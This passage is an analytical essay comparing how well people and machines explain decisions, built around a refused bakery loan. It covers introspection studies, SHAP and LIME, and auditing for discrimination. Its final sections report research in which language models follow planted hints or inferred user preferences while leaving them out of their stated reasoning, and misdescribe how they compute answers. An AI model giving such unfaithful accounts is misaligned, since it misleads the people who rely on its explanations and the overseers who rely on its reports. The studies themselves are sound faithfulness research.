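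One of the most famous priming claims is that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age. The original experiments had 30 participants each. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, researchers' catalogue of findings and attempts to repeat them, lists the claim as reversed and cites a 2012 study with 120 participants among the critiques. The wider literature is disputed. According to the blog Replication Index, a 2016 analysis of 352 effects from 133 studies of word priming found a small average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, but a 2022 reanalysis gave much more pessimistic results.

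These failures also count in favour of people's accounts of themselves. If a word about old age has no effect on how fast someone walks, a participant who denies that it affected her is right. The results of the experiments on stockings, faces and jam still need explaining, because those experiments don't depend on the priming studies.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person had actually given to each feature, then measured the correlation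 between the reported and actual weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no relation.

The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a third study, in which people chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one they had picked, it was 0.57. Some participants had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

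Morris and colleagues also showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they could describe that person's reasoning. These observers did worse than the choosers, whose own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights for homes and five times as much for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that the choosers were drawing on other things they knew about themselves.

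The results were higher than most decision scientists expected. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation, their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Older studies found less self-knowledge partly because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the features in a graded way. Only 40% of the participants in these experiments did. The rest took shortcuts, and a researcher who ignores these will mark some accurate reports as wrong.

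Deciding on a loan is much more like choosing a home from a table than choosing between identical stockings. The loan officer has a list of features, such as income, debts and years in business, and could probably say fairly accurately how much each one counted. But the participants who chose homes had every relevant feature in front of them and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has spelled them out, and that people may be motivated not to know about their own social biases, or not to admit to them.

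The studies suggest that people are fairly good at reporting the considerations they knowingly weighed, and poor at reporting influences they didn't notice or wouldn't approve of. Individuals also differ widely from the average. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, people's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits measured predicted it, including how insightful people believed themselves to be, so the baker can't tell how accurate her loan officer's account is.

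### Expecting to have to answer

In all these experiments, people found out what they had to explain only after they had chosen. Knowing in advance that someone will ask for an explanation can change the decision.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that expecting to justify a judgement makes people think harder and more self-critically only if they know they will have to do so before they form an opinion, and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about both accuracy and how people reached the judgement. People who know the audience's views tend to drift towards them, and people asked to justify a judgement they have already committed to tend to focus on defending it.

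By this standard, the baker's phone call comes too late to improve the decision about her oven, and it may even make a human loan officer defend that decision more stubbornly. But if he knows that every applicant he refuses may ask why, and that an independent reviewer will look at how he reached his decisions, he has a reason to read the next file more carefully.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that having to explain a decision can make it better or worse. It gives the example of American juries, which nobody can compel to explain why they believed a witness. One justification is that public accountability could push jurors towards verdicts that are popular but legally wrong.

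Once trained, the bank's scoring program gives the baker the same score whether or not anyone will ask about it. Expecting questions can still affect the people who build, test and decide to use the program. So part of the value of demanding answers from people doesn't depend on how accurate the answers are, and more accurate reports from a machine wouldn't replace that value.

### What human failure excuses

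The experiments only partly support the parity argument's claim about people. A loan officer who can't detect their own bias may still be able to say that they gave income about twice as much weight as years in business. A machine that can give no reasons therefore accounts for its decisions less well than an ordinary loan officer, although the two may be equally unable to report their biases.

Where people really do fail to account for their own decisions, the failure may be harmful. Vallor and Vierkant object that Tigard passes over this problem. They think philosophers need to explain why it is right to keep demanding answers, though they don't think the evidence refutes theories of responsibility that require people to know why they act. A defender of those theories can dispute the findings or argue that people know enough.

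Their own explanation is that responsible agency is a skill that takes constant practice, like mountain biking, rather than something a person simply has, like lactose intolerance. People keep up the skill partly by responding to others' anger, hurt and gratitude, so asking someone for her reasons can make sense even if she turns out not to know them.

Vallor and Vierkant imagine a doctor whose mistaken diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, she can't say why she read the symptoms as she did. She could guess at a reason, but she just judged it that way. She and the patient still know that she has to answer for the mistake, and the patient's evident sense of betrayal may lead her to check with a colleague more often. If the diagnosis had come from an automated system that a team of professionals only spot-checked, it would be unclear which of them owed the patient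 an answer, or whether any of them would feel they did.

This gives us a reason to question people that doesn't apply to machines. It holds even if the doctor's account of her reasoning is inaccurate, but it requires her to be open to the patient's reaction, and software isn't. The philosopher Uwe Peters adds that people who give a reason often adjust their later behavior to match it, so even a doubtful reason can become a reliable guide to what they will do.

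Tigard's point that a device can change after a complaint applies here too, and engineers may correct a machine more reliably than a reproach corrects a doctor. Vallor and Vierkant accept that engineers can improve a system's behaviour, but argue that any moral improvement comes from the designers, users and regulators who understand why the complaint was justified. They use the doctor only as an illustration and give no data on how often doctors respond this way. Lerner and Tetlock's review gives some reason for caution, because people who have to defend a decision they have already made may become more committed to it. If the patient's reaction does help, it will probably do so by improving the doctor's next diagnosis, which she hasn't yet committed to.

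### One standard or two

The evidence about people also matters for deciding how much explanation to require of machines. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that critics of opaque software apply a double standard, setting an unrealistically high bar for algorithms, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We are satisfied if a loan officer explains what he believed and what he was trying to achieve, without describing his neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of an algorithm's decisions should take a similar form and needn't describe its inner workings.

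But if people can report their reasons as well as Morris and colleagues found, the case for equal treatment is less convenient for the makers of machines. Equal treatment would then require the bank's software to report fairly accurately how much each factor counted, which a form letter doesn't do.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They argue that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in some kinds of situation, and they apply this to areas including automated transport. Driving shows why their view is appealing. If a driver brakes hard on an empty road and says he thought he saw a dog, other people know roughly what sort of mistake he made, because they make the same sort themselves. If a self-driving car does it, engineers learn very little from the explanation "it detected an obstacle".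 They need to know what in the camera image triggered the braking, and whether every other car with the same software will do the same.

The number of people affected matters for lending too. A scoring system biased against one district can harm more people than a loan officer with the same bias, because it can score every applicant from that district. But a large bank can also impose a biased lending policy without software, so this is a reason to ask more of any decision-maker who affects that many people.

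Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommended holding people and machines to a similar standard "for the present", but left open that the standards might diverge later. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. This would stop people from using software to avoid accountability, and it would spare developers the cost of producing explanations that nobody would demand of a person.

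They list three things we might need from an explanation: the main factors in a decision, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. The experiments suggest that people are best at listing the main factors. They are much less reliable at judging whether a factor made a difference, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants got this wrong about the stockings and the messy crib. With software, we can often check by changing the factor and running the case again, which is impossible with a loan officer who has already read the file.

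Doshi-Velez and colleagues count it as a human strength that people can explain a decision afterwards without having planned to. A doctor who wrote nothing down can still give her reasons if the patient sues. After the card trick, this ability also looks like a risk, because people can nearly always produce an explanation and may do so just as readily when it is false. Software, by contrast, can store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, but only if its designers planned for it. If the bank's system deleted the baker's application data after scoring it, nobody can rerun her case to find out whether her postcode mattered.

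## What can be learned by testing the system from outside

If the bank kept the baker's application, someone with access to its software can run the application again with only her postcode changed. If the score goes up, her postcode counted against her. The result doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, or require anyone to understand the system's weights. Nobody can run this test on a loan officer. The test is the strongest support for the superiority argument.

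### Making discrimination easier to prove

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the law, arguing that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. A woman who sues a firm for rejecting her has to show what rule the hiring manager used, and why. The manager may lie about it or, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest, may not know. If the firm used an algorithm, her lawyers can change one detail of her application and see whether she would have got the job. They can also run thousands of real or invented applicants through it and compare how men and women fare.

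People make most of the important choices about hiring software when they set up its training, by deciding which outcome it should predict, what information it can use and which past cases it learns from. A police force that trains software to predict how many arrests an applicant will make will hire different officers from one that also values rapport with the community. Because a firm has to specify an outcome, lawyers don't have to guess what the firm was looking for. If its managers say they chose to predict punctuality because they value it most, lawyers can check whether past promotions reflected that.

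At the baker's bank, the same inquiry would start with what the software learned to predict. If it learned to imitate the staff's past decisions, it will have picked up any bias in them. Predicting repayment instead wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If staff seldom lent in her district, the software has few cases from which to learn how reliably people there repay.

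These tests are possible only if the bank has kept the training data, the chosen outcome and the software, and lets outsiders experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Companies that sell these systems often want to keep them secret. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that investigators can rerun a decision with a different input without seeing the system's inner workings, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse that test. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to finding out why the software treats a postcode as it does, because investigators need the training data for that. The baker can't run these tests herself, so she depends on the bank, a regulator or a court to do it.

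### The baker's refusal in numbers

Suppose that only a low income and a short credit history count against the baker, and that the software approves any application that scores at least 0.45. Someone at the bank runs her file four times, once for each combination of the two problems being present or corrected.

| Problems in the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | Approve |
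| Low income only | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Short credit history only | 0.50 | Approve |
| Both (the baker's real file) | 0.10 | Refuse |

Low income alone causes a drop of 0.20 and a short history alone causes a drop of 0.10, but together they cause a drop of 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, so it isn't obvious how much of the total drop to attribute to each.

A popular way of dividing it comes from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of his idea to create SHAP, now a standard tool for explaining the output of machine-learning systems. The analyst starts from a comparison file, here the one with neither problem, and introduces the baker's problems one at a time, noting how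 far the score falls at each step. The analyst does this in every possible order and averages the falls for each factor:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, *S* is a group of factors that already have the baker's values, and *v(S)* is the score at that point. The square brackets contain the change in the score when factor *i* joins them. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. Two factors have only two orderings, so each fraction is one half:

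$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 - 0.60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 - 0.50) = -0.30$$

$$\phi_{\text{history}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 - 0.60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 - 0.40) = -0.20$$

The two values add up to the full drop of 0.50. In effect, the calculation splits the extra 0.20 equally between income and credit history.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have to be different for her to get a different decision. The table shows that correcting her income alone raises her score to 0.50, and the software approves the loan, while correcting her credit history alone raises it only to 0.40, and the software still refuses. An employee could correctly tell her that her short history lowered her score, but he would be wrong to add that a longer one would have changed the decision.

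The baker could easily mistake a Shapley value for advice. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people who are told their income decided the matter will reasonably expect approval once it rises. The −0.20 for credit history doesn't justify that expectation, and she could spend two years building a longer history and be refused again. Even the counterfactual answer describes only the software that scored her, which the bank may have retrained by the time she reapplies. Raising her income by taking a second job may also change other entries in her file, which typing in a higher figure does not.

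### What the sum leaves out

Lundberg and Lee call the adding-up property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values divide up a score in a way that has this property and two others. The other two are that a factor missing from the case gets no share, and that a factor's share never shrinks when the model changes so that the factor contributes more.

No loan officer could divide up a decision so exactly, but the machine's account is complete only in the sense that its parts add up to the total. It may omit things that made a difference to the decision, such as the cutoff. If the bank raised the cutoff to 0.55, correcting the baker's income would no longer be enough to get her the loan, yet the Shapley values would stay the same. They also don't explain why the software penalises the combination so heavily, which depends on the cases it learned from.

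A factor can account for a large share of a decision without being a good reason for it. The arithmetic would be the same if the software penalised an address east of the river instead of a low income.

### Methods that disagree

LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and records the system's score for each. It then fits a simple formula in which every factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, giving the most weight to the copies most like the real file. Suppose an analyst set it to give almost no weight to the file with both problems corrected, which differs most from the baker's. LIME would then attribute a loss of about 0.40 to her low income and about 0.30 to her short history, the amounts she would gain by correcting each one alone. These add up to 0.70, although the two problems together lowered her score by only 0.50. Neither analysis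 contains a mistake, because SHAP divides the gap between the baker and an applicant with neither problem, whereas LIME describes how scores change close to her own file.

Explanation methods can disagree even about whether a factor helped or hurt. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements between explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

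The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, which had only seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, inputs that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about a set of loan applicants described by 20 inputs. SHAP and LIME agreed closely about a system that recognised objects in photographs, so the problem varies with the kind of data. But when Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

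Pratama and Tseng (2026) got a similar result in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, using a scoring system they built from a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the agreement between their orderings was too weak to distinguish from chance. An engineer looking for faults might manage with that, but it's a problem for a letter with room for only two reasons, because the ordering determines which two are given.

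*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the scoring model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. This would spare data scientists the difficult choice between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both misrepresent how the model reached its score.

When two explanations of a decision disagree, researchers can test which is more faithful to the model, but the tests can disagree too. In one test, they delete the inputs that an explanation picks out and measure how far the model's score falls. In another, they keep only those inputs and measure how much of the score remains. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It concludes that a request for a faithful explanation is incomplete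 until someone specifies what the explanation should convey about the model, which depends partly on what the explanation is for.

Their example of a refused loan shows why this matters. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 when they occur together, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If a credit agency had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

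American lenders may have to give applicants such reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing them in essentially this way. Ranking factors by how much the applicant would gain from correcting each one isn't a full solution either. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the software applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting just one, so neither would appear to matter.

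### Compared with whom?

The baker's Shapley values came from comparing her with an applicant who had neither problem. Suppose the bank instead compares her with someone it only just approved, who has the same short credit history but an adequate income, and so scores 0.50. Her income now accounts for the whole gap of 0.40 and her credit history for none of it, although neither her file nor the software has changed.

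In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect in simulated credit records. One declined applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment was the leading reason for the low score. When they instead used people who had narrowly passed but whose payment records were more similar to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the leading reason was credit use. They note that an explanation can add up exactly even when it rests on an inappropriate comparison.

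Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with someone close to the approval line, because she wants to know where she fell short. Official American guidance includes this kind of comparison as an example. The Wells Fargo researchers also allowed for it, but their own illustration used a profile with favourable values on every input. Comparison near the line is sensible for a baker who plans to reapply, but it would serve her badly if the credit agency had got her history wrong, because the explanation might not mention her history.

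How a bank records its data can also affect the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example where sorting ages into bands changes the SHAP explanation for a rejected applicant, even though the applicant is still rejected. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this more widely by grouping the values of one input while keeping the model fixed. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed a lot while the class stayed the same.

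The order of importance barely changed, however, so a letter listing the main reasons would probably stay the same even if the exact figures didn't. LIME's values changed less than SHAP's, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when Patel repeated the same analysis.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that exact records let software avoid the cognitive biases that make human explanations unreliable. But people still have to choose the method, the comparison and the groupings that turn a record into an explanation.

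### Inputs that move together

Rerunning a case with one input changed also assumes that the input could change on its own. A borrower's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used can't change independently, because any two of them determine the third. Changing only one produces a file that no real person could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore change all three together, but the result doesn't show which of them should be named in the letter. Some of the shortcuts that make SHAP practical also assume that inputs vary independently, which is unlikely to be true of income and postcode.

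Duplicate entries cause a different problem. If two entries in a borrower's file record the same late payment, removing either one takes away no information, because the other remains. Sudjianto and Burakov show that a measure of what each entry adds to the rest of the file would be zero for both, even if the late payment reveals a lot about the borrower.

This overlap also weakens the test for discrimination. If the bank's software never receives an applicant's race, an investigator has no entry to change. But in the United States race is often closely correlated with neighbourhood, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that an algorithm without access to race may still use a proxy for it. Investigators can't find a proxy without data on race, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to let designers collect such data, solely to check that the system works properly.

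Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose looking for unjustified differences in outcomes instead of estimating the effect of race. They would say a firm discriminates if it favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if no one intended to or considered race. A regulator could use this approach to check whether the bank turns down reliable borrowers from the baker's district more often than equally reliable ones elsewhere. The approach also works for loan officers' decisions, so the machine has less of an advantage here. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues say of statistical evidence generally, it can't establish who was at fault in a particular decision.

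### Passing the test dishonestly

These difficulties arise even when the bank is honest. LIME and SHAP query the system with unrealistic files, which a dishonest bank could exploit. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can deliberately fool both methods, as do Pratama and Tseng. For example, a bank could add a filter that detects artificial files, then score those files by a harmless rule and real applicants by postcode. The explanations would then describe the harmless rule. An investigator with the full code might find the filter, but one who could only submit test cases might not.

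Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on explanations. Outsiders train their own model on a bank's data to predict the same outcome as the bank's model. If theirs predicts significantly better, the bank either built its model poorly or built it to do something besides predict.

A bank may not need to cheat, though. Shanklin and colleagues mention the concern that a company with several defensible explanations can pick the one that is hardest to contest. A loan officer can do much the same by giving the most respectable of several reasons. But an auditor with access to the bank's system can calculate the explanations the bank didn't choose.

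### Models that people can read

People need these methods only because they can't read the original model. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". According to Pratama and Tseng, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, given the failures of after-the-fact explanation, high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, also call for such models, partly because they think explanations added afterwards can give people a false sense of control. They call a model transparent if a person can work through its calculation and explain each part.

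The table of the baker's four scores is a model of this kind. Anyone can look up the effect of each problem alone and of both together, and Shapley values are useful only for reducing the table to one number per factor. But the table doubles with each added yes-or-no factor, so with 20 factors it would have more than a million rows.

Lenders have long used a more compact alternative, the scorecard, which gives each characteristic a fixed number of points. If the bank's scorecard started at 0.60 and subtracted 0.20 for a low income and 0.10 for a short history, the baker would score 0.30. SHAP and LIME would give the same breakdown if they used the same comparison, but neither would be needed because the scorecard already shows it.

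Sudjianto and Burakov note that a conventional scorecard gives the same value to someone using 85% of their credit whether they have a clean 15-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. A more flexible model can take the rest of the record into account, which may be fairer to the borrower with the clean record.

Banks also worry that a readable model would be less accurate. Pratama and Tseng combined five models into a system that ranked applicants by risk better than any single model they tried. But at the cutoff they chose, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a well-tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. The result is stronger evidence against very elaborate models than for readable ones, because a random forest combines many decision trees and is also hard to read. Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of tree-based models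 over logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard, as "material but not overwhelming". A bank would have to measure the difference on its own loans to know how much it would lose by using a readable model.

If the bank published its scorecard, the baker could check her score without access to the bank's computers. She could see whether she lost points for her postcode and object if she did, but she might not notice a proxy with a less suspicious name.

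## What language models say about their own decisions

The baker can't question a scorecard, but suppose the bank lets a language model such as ChatGPT decide on her application instead. If the model rejects it, she can ask the model why and get a reply. The superiority argument requires a machine with access to its own process, and a language model looks like a good candidate. Whether its reply reflects the real process depends on how the model produces that reply.

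### How a model produces an explanation

When the baker asks why the model refused her, the chat software joins her file, the refusal and her question into one text. The model calculates a large set of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word in the text. It then uses these numbers to give every possible next word a probability. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model produced the refusal in the same way. This process doesn't create a log of the decision, so the model has none to draw on when it explains the refusal.

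If she asks in the same conversation, the activations that led to the refusal can still influence the explanation, because the network's attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. But if she pastes the refusal letter into a new conversation without her file, the model has only the letter to go on, much like the employee who could see only her score.

Ordinary training does little to make the model use those activations accurately. Developers first train it to predict text, much of it written by people, including many explanations of decisions. They then reward replies that human or automated graders prefer. A grader who reads that the baker's credit history was too short can check whether this explanation is polite, plausible and consistent with her file, but can't see whether the short history caused the decision. *Training Language Models to Explain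 Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision. Nisbett and Wilson thought much the same about people's explanations.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. This text can affect the decision, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But the model can also draw on the baker's file directly, so a factor may influence the result without appearing in the written reasoning.

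### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can find such factors by planting them. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the models followed the pattern on new questions. In their written reasoning, the models justified the answer without mentioning the pattern, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

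Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed account was not more trustworthy.

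Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and bigger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that quoted a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

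In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of its hints, against 39% in the earlier test, but this does not show that models became twice as honest in a year. Young thinks the difference is partly due to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method also affects the results. When Young used keyword matching backed by a panel of three models instead of a single model as judge, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

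A customer may see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select one option, which gave them little reason to add an explanation. Even so, a bank that displays only the final answer may be withholding the more accurate account.

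Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, made the test more like current use, in which models increasingly work as agents that look up emails, notes and records for themselves. The researchers wrote scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the model a clue to the user's leanings. Some clues were plain summaries, while others were raw material, such as the user's browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a search the model had supposedly run.

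Across the four combinations, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's preference. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue. For all 15 models tested, the chain of thought stated this decision less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the clue came from a search. The gap for search clues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

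Suppose a loan officer asks a model to recommend a decision on the baker's file, and the model also reads the officer's emails, which show that he distrusts seasonal businesses. On this evidence, the model may well lean toward his view without saying so in its reasoning. Asking it to be more open may not help. Gema and colleagues compared how often models followed a clue without saying so when it came from the user's message and when it came from a search. When they told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between the two rates shrank for seven models and grew for four. In four of the seven, it shrank mostly because the models had become less open about clues in the user's message.

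A model may also make its decision before it writes its chain of thought. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers to read a model's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers could predict whether it would use a hint, and they did so as well as another model that had read the whole chain of thought. Other researchers have cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changes. Young reports that in Claude models, whether it changed depended heavily on the task, so the written reasoning drives the answer only some of the time.

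People don't do obviously better on comparable tests. Fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the swinging cord that had helped them. That is close to the 2025 rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and well below the average in Young's study. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because most of Young's hints were sentences in the question, whereas Maier set the cord swinging as if by accident.

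### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Planted hints can reveal that a model's account of its decision leaves something out. To check whether the rest is true, researchers have to examine the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic.

Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or rhyming. They then traced which features activated which others to produce a particular output. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and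 activated those for California, and the output changed to Sacramento.

When researchers traced how a language model adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

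The model learned to explain addition from text in which people described how people add. Nobody taught it the method it actually uses, which developed because it produced correct answers during training. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by manipulating the spirals. Those models are unlikely to have learned to describe this method from a textbook.

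The model's reply correctly justifies the answer 95 but falsely explains how the model got there. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because anyone can check the sum, but it matters much more when the model is explaining why a loan was refused.

Circuit tracing can't yet settle many such cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Newer methods are meant to make the comparison routine. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) generate verbal descriptions of the internal computation behind each word of a chain of thought, then train a classifier on those descriptions to find where the written reasoning departs from the computation.

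### Models that predict and describe themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-reports, developers could add training that does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) first asked a model to predict its own behavior, for example whether it would give an even or an odd number if asked to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. They then gave it the sequence separately and compared its answer with the prediction.

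Without training on their own behaviour, models predicted it about as well as someone who always guessed the most common response. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether a model had information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

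This is good evidence that the models used information about themselves that outsiders lacked, but it is a limited kind of self-knowledge. A model could work out its response internally and then report one property of it, without representing anything about why it responds that way. Similarly, a loan officer who could say only that he would refuse the baker again wouldn't have told her why. The models also failed when they had to predict long responses, such as stories.

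In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested reports of reasons more directly. One of them, Adam Morris, also led the study of people choosing homes to rent. When researchers study people, they have to infer from the choices how much each factor really counted, but with a model they can set this themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as between flats, loans or holidays. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher score:

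$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here *o* is an option, *o_i* is its value on attribute *i* (on a standard scale), and *ω_i* is the weight of that attribute. A character with a weight of −80 for ceiling height strongly prefers low ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices, used these to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Because the weights were random and the conversations were separate, the models couldn't work out the answer from common sense or by looking back at their choices.

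The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions that hadn't been trained on the choices scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports weren't just guesses about what most people want. After the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters correctly, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences they already had.

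People in Morris's human studies had higher average correlations than the trained models for homes and lower ones for films. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human ones average a separate correlation for each person, while the models' pool all the characters. But they suggest that two models from 2024, after some training, could report their weights about as well as people do without training. That supports parity more than superiority, though it differs from Tigard's parity because both people and models do fairly well.

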